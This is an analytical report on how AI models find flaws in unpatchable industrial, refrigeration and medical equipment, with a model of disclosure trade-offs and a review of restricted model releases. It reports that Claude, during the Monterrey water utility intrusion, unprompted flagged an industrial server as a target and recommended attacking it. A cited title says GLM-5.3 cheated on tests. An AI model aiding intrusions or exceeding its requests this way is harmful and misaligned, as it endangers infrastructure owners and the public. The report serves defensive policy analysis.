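Roland Lindsey of Finite State, a firmware analysis company, went further in the same article and said that detecting serious flaws in firmware is "now trivial". Forescout's results do not support this, because its system missed most of the flaws that people had already found, and about two thirds of its candidate flaws were invalid.

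The maintainers of EPICS have released a corrected version, but many sites will be slow to install it. The software keeps a particle beam stable by repeating the same operations with the same timing, and an accelerator may run this way for decades between rebuilds. Because an update could change the timing, staff have to rebuild the control system to install it, which means stopping the experiments. Krell says that facilities freeze their installations for years at a time for this reason, and that vulnerable versions stay in use long after a fix exists.

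At a frozen site, the date of the next shutdown matters more than how quickly the maintainers write a patch. A 30-day disclosure deadline could pass months before the site can install the fix. Krell concludes that "remediation capacity is the scarce resource now", and proposes letting only authorised machines access the control software until the fix is installed. A site can usually make that change without stopping the beam.

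### Refrigeration controllers

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems at at least 350 French supermarkets. Food spoiled, some units reached 50°C, and fires reportedly broke out at several stores, according to Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026). Two security companies soon published tests of AI on refrigeration controllers from one manufacturer, Danfoss. They used AI to find three flaws that were already public and that Danfoss had fixed in 2025, but found no new ones.

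Claroty gave an AI agent a controller's software, along with the public identifiers and general categories of three flaws in it that Claroty researchers had disclosed. Zaltzman (2026), in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, reports that the agent reproduced the flaws and took full control of a device in the laboratory in about 28 minutes, for about $6. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercially available mid-range model.

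The agent reproduced two of the flaws but confidently pursued a wrong approach to the third until a researcher redirected it and gave it a better tool. Claroty's staff could see the mistake at once because they knew the correct answer. An attacker who didn't know the answer would probably have taken longer to notice it.

The test still weakens the case for warning owners without giving details. A warning can hardly contain less than a flaw's public identifier and category, and those were enough to start from. Withholding the technical details may therefore give owners little extra time.

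Finite State gave its own AI system the same controller's compiled software without telling it what to look for. Within hours, the system found two of the three flaws, including the one that Claroty's agent had needed help with. This test was closer to real discovery than Claroty's, but the flaws were public by then, and the underlying model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The same doubt applies to tests on old smart contract thefts. Finite State confirmed one of the two findings in the laboratory and the other only by reading the code. It did not demonstrate a complete remote attack.

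Danfoss's fix did not reach everyone. Some stores were still running outdated software at the time of the French attacks, and Danfoss had already stopped supporting two older controllers. Security Buzz reports that the owners of that equipment could only replace or isolate it.

Nobody has shown that AI played any part in the French attacks. They affected equipment from several manufacturers, and investigators had not established how the attackers first got in or whether they used the flaws Claroty had published. According to Danfoss, similar attacks hit 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel in 2022, before AI models could find such flaws. The company says the Israeli stores lacked adequate firewalls or other protection for remote access. Danfoss has an interest in blaming its customers' networks, but the earlier attacks suggest that people could cause this kind of damage without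 AI to find flaws for them.

### From control of a computer to damage

The French attackers caused physical damage, which none of these AI tests did. Forescout confirmed flaws in components, Cipher found errors in control software, and Claroty took over a controller on a laboratory bench. Someone who controls a machine's computer may still have more work to do before they can damage the machine.

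Industrial controllers probably leave the largest gap. In September 2026 Forescout used an AI model to adapt a known attack on such controllers in a test environment, with heavy guidance from its researchers, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that large obstacles remained before an AI could do this without human guidance.

The size of the gap depends on the equipment. A chemical plant may have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range, and operators who would notice something odd. An attacker would have to understand the process as well as the software, and a model that reads code well cannot necessarily predict how a particular plant behaves. The spoiled food in France suggests that simpler equipment can have far fewer of these obstacles to damage.

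Researchers have good reasons not to wreck an expensive machine or publish instructions for doing so, and most stop once they have shown that a flaw is real, so the lack of demonstrations is not proof of safety. The tests so far are strong evidence that AI makes flaws in such equipment easier to find, but weak evidence either way about how much more physical damage will follow.

### Medical devices

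None of these studies tested a complete medical device, so they provide only thin, indirect evidence about pumps, monitors and scanners. The strongest link is that Forescout examined TCP/IP stacks that manufacturers use in medical equipment as well as in industrial controllers. Project Memoria is also linked to medical devices, because Forescout found 13 of its flaws, all in a component called Nucleus, together with Medigate, which specialises in the security of hospital devices.

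A flaw in a shared component is a reason to examine a medical device, but it affects the device only if the device contains a vulnerable version of the component and uses the faulty code. The effect on a patient then depends on what the device does when the flaw is triggered. A pump that handles network messages on a separate processor might lose its connection to the nurses' station but keep delivering the right dose, while the treatment itself could be at risk if the same processor also controls the dose. Only a test on the actual device can show what happens, and the number of flaws in the component doesn't predict the result.

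Checking a medical device includes showing whether a flaw could change the treatment, which Forescout did not have to do. A manufacturer that still supports the device has the source code, spare units and staff who know how it should behave. For a discontinued pump, a hospital group or an independent laboratory would have to do all the checking without the source code, and perhaps with a single second-hand unit.

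The missing evidence matters more for hospitals than for supermarkets, which lose little by cutting an old freezer controller off from the internet. A hospital that disconnects a patient monitor may lose the alarm that calls a nurse, so it needs to know whether a flaw in the monitor's networking software is dangerous enough to justify disconnecting it. Nobody has measured that risk on the hospital's device.

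## Whether someone else would find the flaw anyway

Secrecy protects an unpatchable system only while nobody else finds the flaw, so much of the dispute over release depends on how likely that is. Supporters of broad release mostly expect attackers to find the flaw soon, so they think secrecy would only keep owners from preparing. Supporters of limits expect many flaws in obscure equipment to stay unknown for years unless somebody makes them easy to find. A hospital deciding whether to disconnect a vulnerable patient monitor has to make the same estimate, because it would give up something useful, which makes sense only if an attacker is likely to find the flaw.

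Researchers call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Rediscovery matters in a browser for the weeks or months before users install a patch, but a controller that will run unpatched until 2041 is exposed for fifteen years, so even a low yearly rate adds up.

### Rescorla's argument against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla concluded that it may not be. Publishing a flaw with its patch also informs attackers, who can then attack everyone slow to install the patch. The patch protects users from attackers who would have found the flaw independently, but there are few of them if rediscovery is rare. Rescorla also saw little sign in public records that finding flaws gradually uses up the supply, so an attacker who lost one flaw could presumably find another.

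The argument is stronger for a product that nobody can patch, since publication still informs attackers but cannot lead to a repair. It depends on rediscovery being rare, though, and in 2004 there was little data on that. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) still found "very little rigorous research" on the question. It gave Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, as a counterexample to the claim that rediscovery is rare. Nobody reported Heartbleed for three years, and then a Google engineer and a separate group of researchers found it within days of each other.

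### Two measurements from 2017

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about. The flaws came from a company that sold them to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports RAND's findings that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws a year and that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

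Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, found much higher rates. In their data, at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. The overall rate generally rose over the eight years they studied, reaching 19.6% in 2016, and they believed it was higher still for some types of software.

The two studies looked at different flaws. A company that sells secret flaws has good reason to stock ones that others are unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris included flaws in Android and the Chrome browser. Many researchers examine that software, some hoping for rewards, so several people may report the same fairly obvious mistake.

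They also counted different events. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines RAND's collision rate as the share of flaws that someone else discovers and discloses in a given period. If a criminal or another government found one of the 200 flaws and did not disclose it, RAND could not count the discovery. The 5.7% figure therefore probably underestimates how often anyone else finds such a flaw, and it leaves out the finders who worry owners most.

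The share of flaws found again also depends on the length of the period measured, as Herr and Ablon point out. For Android, it was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days, and only slightly above 21% within 120 days. Most of the second discoveries came soon after the first. This may be partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, but that doesn't explain Heartbleed, which followed the same pattern. A new tool, or new interest in a piece of code, can lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time.

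Craig Young of the security company Tripwire called RAND's study "very unscientific", partly because 200 flaws are a small fraction of those found each year, Information Security Buzz reported. The sample's source is a bigger problem than its size. Even a much larger sample from the same kind of seller would reveal little about flaws in old pumps, which are probably easier to find but have had fewer people looking for them.

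The difference between the two estimates affects whether governments should disclose the flaws they hold. If rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw that the NSA holds, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Herr, Schneier and Morris, however, combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held, and found that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use by attackers each year.

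Some of the flaws RAND studied also disappeared when the maker changed the code for other reasons and removed them without noticing. Flaws in abandoned products can't disappear this way, because the maker no longer changes the code.

### The server firmware flaw

Most hardware makers build their firmware on EDK II, an open-source project. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found the same flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a machine start up over a network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) and ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) give most of the dates.

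| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty code entered the project |
| May 2026 | Google's firmware security team found the flaw using its Gemini models |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model found it from the code alone |
| September 2026 | AMI, a firmware supplier, posted a description and a fix in public |
| 15 October 2026 | The project merged a fix |
| 22 October 2026 | The project published an advisory, with a severity score of 9.5 |
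| Mid-November 2026 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise built corrected firmware for several server lines |
| Early December 2026 | Other vendors' updates were still arriving |
| January 2027 | The finders had planned to disclose the flaw |

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the finders at Google and Anthropic had arranged to keep the flaw secret until January. AMI revealed both the flaw and the fix in a public post before then, and the project published its advisory after the finders learned of the post.

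Within about four months of Google's discovery, someone else found the flaw and the secret also leaked. Both finders were honest, but if the second had been a criminal, Google would probably not have known, and server owners would have had no reason to turn off network start-up where they did not need it.

Even a perfect embargo would have ended too early for many owners. ThreatRoundup reports Anthropic's estimate that critical fixes of this kind take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use, and Supermicro was offering corrected firmware for many older boards only on request. According to Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, the security researcher HD Moore expects the flaw to be a "forever" bug in unsupported systems. Exploit code was public by 2 December, though nobody had reported an attack.

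People had plenty of chances to find the flaw earlier. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, maintainers revised the code four times, auditors reviewed it and automated testing projects targeted it. After 18 years without a known discovery, two discoveries within four months are unlikely to be a coincidence. Both companies had models that had recently become capable of this work, and both had reason to examine this code. Researchers had found nine flaws in the same networking package in 2024, and in February 2026 the project ranked it as the most urgent of its packages without a maintainer.

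However, one case is not enough to estimate how often someone else would find the same flaw. It makes the news when two AI companies find the same flaw, but outsiders don't hear about a flaw that one company has found and kept private. Server firmware also gets far more attention than the heating controller in an old building.

### How much AI has raised the rate

One reason Anthropic gave for its shorter disclosure deadlines is that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". It didn't give a rate of rediscovery, but it could estimate one by counting how often maintainers reply that they already have a report of the same flaw.

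The claim is plausible, because people using the same few models are likely to find the same flaws. Peng and colleagues saw this with smart contracts, where their agents found some flaws almost every time and others never. If other software is similar, an average rediscovery rate is of limited use, because some flaws are almost certain to turn up again when anyone runs a good model on the code, while others may stay hidden for years.

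Forescout's system rediscovered 33 known flaws, but it used rules based partly on the earlier investigations. Smart contracts offer a clearer example of independent rediscovery. An attacker exploited a flaw in one four days after Anthropic's models found it.

Some maintainers have already given up on secrecy for flaws that AI finds. According to ThreatRoundup, EDK II's maintainers argue that secrecy achieves little when another company's AI can cheaply find the same flaw. Jeremy Stanley was tempted by the same conclusion and asked, in the message that Walton quotes, whether shorter embargoes might reduce the risk. Maintainers lose little by ending an embargo early if a fix is nearly ready, but the owner of an unpatchable device loses any remaining secrecy and gets no fix.

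A finder can test a specific flaw instead of relying on an average. Before deciding whether to keep the flaw secret, the finder could run several publicly available models on the same code, without hints, and count how often they report it. Anthropic ran a similar check on the flaws behind the Fable 5 order. If a cheap public model finds the flaw in most attempts, keeping it secret will not protect owners for long. If no model finds it, the secret may last longer, although the next generation of models could find it.

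### Publication, silence and private notice in numbers

An invented example shows how much the rediscovery rate matters. Someone finds a serious flaw in a device that nobody can patch. There are 1,000 of these devices, and all of them will stay in use for another 15 years. If the owners learn of the flaw, 60% protect their devices within a year and the rest never do. An unprotected device is exposed in any year when attackers know about the flaw.

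Publication reveals the flaw to attackers at once. The 400 devices whose owners do nothing are exposed for all 15 years, or 6,000 device-years. Counting a full year of exposure for each of the other 600 devices brings the total to 6,600 device-years.

Under silence nobody protects a device, and all 1,000 become exposed when someone else finds the flaw. Suppose that the chance of this is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance that the flaw is still secret after *t* years is then (1 − *r*)^*t*. Adding up that chance over the whole period gives the average number of years for which the secret lasts. Subtracting this from the length of the period gives the average exposure of one unprotected device, *E*:

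*E*(*t*) = *t* − [1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*] ÷ [−ln(1 − *r*)]

If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is RAND's 5.7% a year, the flaw stays secret for an average of 9.97 of the 15 years, and each device is exposed for the other 5.03. If the chance is 40% a year, a figure invented to represent a time when many people search with AI, the flaw stays secret for an average of less than two years.

With private notice, the finder tells only the owners. Those who do nothing are as exposed as they would be under silence, and those who act are exposed only if someone else finds the flaw during the first year. For *N* devices, *T* years of remaining use and a share *s* of owners who act, the totals are:

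- Publication: *N* × [(1 − *s*) × *T* + *s*]
- Silence: *N* × *E*(*T*)
- Private notice: *N* × [(1 − *s*) × *E*(*T*) + *s* × *E*(1)]

| Exposed device-years | Rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Rediscovery at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| Silence | 5,030 | 13,040 |
| Private notice that never leaks | 2,030 | 5,350 |

For this device, publication and silence lead to the same number of exposed device-years when the yearly chance of rediscovery is about 8%. Two studies from the same year fall on either side of that figure. RAND's estimate is lower, which favours silence. Herr, Schneier and Morris found 15% to 20%, which, treated as a yearly chance, would leave between 9,380 and 10,680 exposed device-years under silence and so favours publication.

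The rate is also unlikely to stay constant for 15 years while models improve. If it were 5.7% for two years and 40% after that, silence would leave about 11,370 exposed device-years, not much better than if the rate were 40% from the start. A finder's judgment that today's models would miss a flaw is therefore weak evidence that it will stay undiscovered for most of the device's remaining life.

Other simplifications make silence look worse than it is. The example assumes that every rediscovery gives all attackers the flaw, as publication would, but an intelligence service that finds it may use it against a handful of targets. Some second finders are honest, as in the EDK II case. Owners might also learn of a rediscovery when attacks begin. If they always heard at once, and 60% then protected their devices within a year, silence would leave about 2,350 exposed device-years at the lower rate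 and 5,820 at the higher one, both below the 6,600 for publication. That result depends on someone noticing the first attacks and recognising the flaw behind them, which is unlikely on equipment that nobody monitors.

### How many owners act

The share of owners who act on a warning can matter as much as the rate at which others find the flaw. If the finder stays silent, that share has no effect on exposure, because no owner has been told.

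| Share of owners who act | Publication | Yearly rediscovery at which publication and silence break even | Private notice, 5.7% | Private notice, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,200 | 30% | 4,030 | 10,480 |
| 40% | 9,400 | 15% | 3,030 | 7,910 |
| 60% | 6,600 | 8% | 2,030 | 5,350 |
| 80% | 3,800 | 4% | 1,030 | 2,780 |

Most owners of home routers never read security advice, so publishing a router flaw does more harm than silence unless someone else is very likely to find it. For a controller that a few dozen utilities run, 80% of owners might act, and publishing would then be better than silence even at RAND's rediscovery rate. A finder who plans to publish can therefore improve the result by first making sure owners will hear about the flaw and have something simple to do about it.

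### Leaks and owners whom nobody can reach

Private notice does best in every row of the table, but the table assumes that all the owners hear about the flaw and none reveals it. Embargoes among professionals fail regularly. Kershaw lists two others that broke in a single week of October 2026, one of them when a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. The six-month embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early. That was a small failure for companies about to release fixes, but owners without a patch would need the secret to last for years.

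A leak has the same effect as rediscovery, so the formula can combine both into one yearly chance. If 60% of owners act and the yearly chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, private notice does better than silence until the combined chance reaches about 31%, which corresponds to a yearly leak chance of about 27%. Forty utilities could probably keep the chance of a leak well below that, but several thousand unrelated owners might not. Even if the notice leaked immediately, it would be no worse than publication in this example, provided the same number of owners acted.

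That condition is hard to meet because the finder may not be able to identify many of the owners. If private notice reaches only half of them, 30% of all owners act instead of 60%. That leaves about 3,530 exposed device-years at the lower rediscovery rate and 9,200 at the higher one. Publication leaves 6,600, so it becomes the better choice once rediscovery passes about 15% a year. For a discontinued product whose sales records are gone, finding the owners may therefore reduce exposure more than keeping the flaw secret.

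## How long restricted access keeps attackers behind

Restricting access to a model that can find a flaw lowers the chance that someone else will also find it, but only until attackers have a comparable model. The release dates of later models show roughly how long that took for Claude Mythos Preview.

### From April to late August

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general sale, as Chmura (2026) records in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. On 14 August Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Zhipu considered the model capable enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the public release at about 28 August, which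 fits Blanco's statement that the weights had been out for more than a month by 6 October. Anyone who wanted to download a comparable model therefore had to wait about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Zhipu gave selected security partners access first, in a scheme that Baptista and Chen compare to Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher they quote, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

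In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The gap between Mythos Preview and other models was much larger in an earlier test on 41 known flaws, which Anthropic describes. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of success on 21 of them, and the only other model to reach that level did so on two, with the help of specially built tools. Fasano and colleagues also judge GLM-5.3's safeguards too weak to prevent misuse.

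The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body in NIST, published a separate assessment on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, it rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. CAISI has no product to sell, whereas Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has its own limited release to defend. But a ranking among open-weight models does not show how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, so the claim that the two are about equal still rests mainly on Anthropic's test.

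The speed of the improvement is better supported. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 had come out only in June.

### Finding flaws caught up first

Anthropic's lead was shorter in finding flaws than in exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* says that within days of GLM-5.2's release, a benchmark by the code-scanning company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal put the model in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted flaw detection. This supports Schneier's doubts that Mythos was superior at finding flaws. But Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance after combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how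 well a model builds exploits.

CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a long attack on a simulated network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

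| Ability compared | Closed model | Open-weight model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flaws in code | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Ten weeks |
| Building exploits | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Just under five months |
| Cyber ability overall | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Eight months |

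The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap for longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind comparable closed models. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI and AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also scored above GLM-5.2, so the gap does not depend on one company.

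The ten-week figure may be too short for the equipment discussed here. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had relied to some extent on code memorized in training. Closed models did this too. Good scores on open-source software may therefore exaggerate how well the model would do on a discontinued controller's private firmware, though its training data may include any open-source components in that firmware.

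### Who had the head start

Only Glasswing's launch partners had the full 143 days. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined on 2 June had about 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights became public. A small utility that waited for Anthropic's verification scheme could not apply until more than five weeks after the weights became public, though it could have applied to OpenAI earlier.

Some attackers may have waited less than 143 days. GPT-5.5, which British testers considered comparable to Mythos, was already on general sale in May, though OpenAI could monitor its customers and cut them off. Zhipu's staff had GLM-5.3 before anyone else, and any government able to demand it from them might have had it early too. However, not every amateur can use a model as soon as it is publicly released. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so most people would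 have to rent powerful computers or find a company that hosts a copy.

Anthropic forecast in June that many companies would have models as capable as its own within 6 to 12 months. One company released such a model in under three months. The forecast could still be right about "many companies", but an owner relying on restricted access has to plan for the first release that attackers can use.

### The water utility in Monterrey

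The best-documented attempt to use AI against industrial systems took place before Mythos Preview existed as a product. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. In January the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility.

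Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack programs written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and revise the tools, and used OpenAI's models to process the data collected. Dragos estimates that this cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude, while surveying the office network, identified a server connected to industrial systems, although the attacker had not asked it to look for them. Claude rated the server a valuable target and recommended attacking it. Two rounds of attempts to get in failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control systems or could see how the plant was running.

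Dragos concludes that the models gave the attacker no new means of attacking industrial equipment, but made the equipment easier to notice. That hurts owners of unpatchable systems, some of whom have been safe partly because an intruder looking for payroll data would not recognise a gateway to the pumps, or would not care about it. An AI model can identify the gateway for an intruder who does not know what it is.

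The case is weak evidence for or against restricting Mythos. The attacker used models that were already on sale, so holding back a later one could not have prevented the intrusion. A stronger model might have found a way past the login that stopped this one, but nobody can tell from the files. Dragos sells systems that monitor industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. Its finding that AI added nothing new is easier to trust, because it had more to gain from making the attack look novel.

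### AI-written tools and industrial controllers

On 19 August, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens S7 controllers at American sites. These programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small computers that run machinery. The agencies list energy, water, chemicals, manufacturing and food among the main targets, and say that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to make such tools.

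The U.S. agencies assessed that the attackers were probably studying sites and testing tools so that they could disrupt operations later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies name neither the attackers nor the AI models they used. They published the warning nine days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, so the downloadable version of that model cannot explain the activity they had seen.

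Attackers have done more damage to controllers without any reported help from AI. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and US Treasury published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It reports that hackers linked to Iran had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. Some victims lost money or had their operations interrupted. A July update adds that the attackers disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so that equipment could become unsafe without its operators knowing. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, before any model could have done much of the work, hackers compromised at least 75 devices.

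### Old flaws and weak passwords

The industrial software company Copia compared the two advisories and points out that neither reports a new flaw in the controllers. In both, the attackers exploited controllers that anyone could reach over the internet and that had weak or no login protection. The August advisory also mentions serious, already public flaws in equipment running outdated software.

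If attackers can get in this way, a model that finds new flaws adds little to what they can already do. The argument is particularly strong for a controller that nobody can patch, because every published flaw in it can still be exploited. After the first serious flaw has made such a device vulnerable, a fortieth makes much less difference unless it offers a way in where the other thirty-nine do not.

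Restricting bug-finding models still has some value. Once an owner has taken a controller off the internet and set proper passwords, an attacker has to look for a flaw in whatever connection remains. New flaws therefore matter most for the most careful owners. They also matter for devices that have no published flaws only because nobody had looked for any. The known attacks may also understate the use of new flaws, because they are the ones investigators managed to explain, which is easier when the attacker used a familiar weakness.

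To use a published flaw against an old controller, an attacker still has to build a working exploit, and many published flaws have never had one. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase, and the August advisory describes attackers preparing to carry them out. So for old equipment, the five-month lead in building exploits probably gave more protection than the ten-week lead in finding flaws, because the flaws without exploits were already in public databases.

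### No attack traced to GLM-5.3 by early October

By 6 October, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco, who was reporting Lambert's view. The attacks on French supermarkets' refrigeration came five days later, and nobody has shown that they involved any AI.

Thirty-nine days is too short to learn much from. In the Monterrey case, the intrusion happened in January, researchers recovered the attacker's files in late February, and Gambit published its findings in April. If a criminal had used GLM-5.3 against a water utility on the day the model was released, and the investigation had moved as quickly, the public would not hear about it until late November.

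Investigators learned what Claude had done in Mexico because they recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. In many other cases, investigators will recover less. A victim usually sees only the finished tools, and if the attacker ran a downloaded model, then without the attacker's files there may be no way to establish which model wrote them.

The absence of cases so far is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the release had set off a wave of destructive attacks within weeks, victims and governments would probably have noticed, even if they could not identify the model. The absence is much less informative about a slow increase in capable attackers, or about intruders who are still preparing, like those in the August advisory.

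### What a few months are worth

Industrial controllers commonly last 10 to 15 years, and some equipment stays in use for 30. Suppose that a restricted model keeps attackers from using a flaw for some months, after which the flaw stays usable until the owner scraps the device. The delay then covers this share of the device's remaining life:

| Remaining life | Delay of ten weeks | Delay of 143 days |
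|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19% | 39% |
| 18 months | 13% | 26% |
| 5 years | 4% | 8% |
| 10 years | 2% | 4% |
| 15 years | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 1.3% |

For a system that will never get a patch and will run for another 15 years, the delay in itself reduces exposure very little. In the invented example of 1,000 devices, publishing the flaw left 6,600 device-years of exposure, with 60% of owners protecting their devices within a year. If owners hear about the flaw 143 days before attackers can use it, each device is exposed for 143 fewer days, and the total falls to about 6,210. Persuading 80% of owners to act lowers the total to 3,800, even without the 143-day delay.

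A delay can help more than this if it changes what owners do. An owner who would have ignored a routine notice may act on a warning that attackers will have the same tools by the end of summer. But most owners of such equipment did not receive a warning through Glasswing in 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep producing stronger models, so they can stay some months ahead of attackers by restricting access to the newest one. Each lead gives a browser's makers time to fix another set of flaws before attackers reach them. For an unpatchable controller, a series of five-month leads only delays attackers, because the old flaws remain and each open-weight release lets attackers use more of them.

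Restricted access helps much more when a device will soon be replaced. If the new one arrives in a year, Mythos Preview's head start of 143 days covers nearly two fifths of the wait, and if it arrives within that time, the head start covers all of it. US agencies that must replace their unsupported edge devices within 12 to 18 months would avoid between a quarter and two fifths of the danger from any flaw that the restriction kept from attackers, provided they had not left the device open in some other way. An owner who replaces a device six months earlier gains more than the head start provides, and does not depend on an AI company keeping its lead.

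## What owners can do about a flaw they cannot patch

A warning about an unpatchable device is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. A large utility with its own network engineers may be able to isolate a vulnerable controller within days. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman (2026) told a US House subcommittee in May that the superintendent at some small water utilities is also the groundskeeper and the IT person. Those utilities might not be able to act on the same warning.

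Owners of industrial and medical equipment can take five main steps, each of which requires different information from whoever found the flaw.

| Step | What the finder has to disclose | Does it help against flaws nobody has reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Affected makes, models and versions | Only by making the other steps possible |
| Isolation | Which devices are affected | Yes, while the separation lasts |
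| Filtering out known attacks | Technical details, which the firewall's maker needs | No |
| Running equipment by hand | What the device might do or stop doing | Yes |
| Replacement | Whether newer models have the same flaw | Only if the new model gets patches |

### Finding the equipment

Owners often don't know everything connected to their networks. Lee points out that old systems produce recognisable network traffic, so a monitoring tool can identify and list them. Forescout, which sells such tools, puts this inventory ahead of every other step because an owner cannot isolate a device without knowing it exists.

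The cost of finding the devices on a site is mainly staff time and the monitoring tool. A tool that only monitors network traffic will miss a device that is switched off, while one that sends test messages finds more but can crash an old controller. Someone usually has to walk round the site as well.

Even a complete list of devices may not show which ones contain a vulnerable component because, as Corman notes, many industrial products predate any requirement to list their components.

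### Isolation, and how it wears away

Isolating a device removes the connections an attacker could use to reach it. In the simplest version, the owner configures the network so that only a few authorised computers can communicate with the device. Lee recommends this for industrial equipment because it usually exchanges data with only a few other systems, so strict limits seldom interfere with its work. Most network equipment already supports such settings, which keeps the cost down.

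In guidance written with international partners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls this kind of separation "minimally effective" and accepts it only as an interim measure. An attacker who takes over the network equipment can undo its settings. The guidance is for operators of vital services who may face state-backed hackers, while Lee, who works for the network equipment maker Cisco, addresses a wider group of owners. The settings are a reasonable first step for the owner of one old heating controller, but a power company should go further.

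For vital systems, the Australian guidance recommends physical separation from the office network, with no shared switches or computers. Operators first map every connection, including those suppliers use for remote maintenance. They then have to give the plant its own versions of services it used to share, such as logins, backups and clocks. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* urges water utilities to find these dependencies early, because any they overlook could stop the plant when they disconnect it. Operators should also practise disconnecting in stages, starting with remote workers, and keep a paper copy of the plan.

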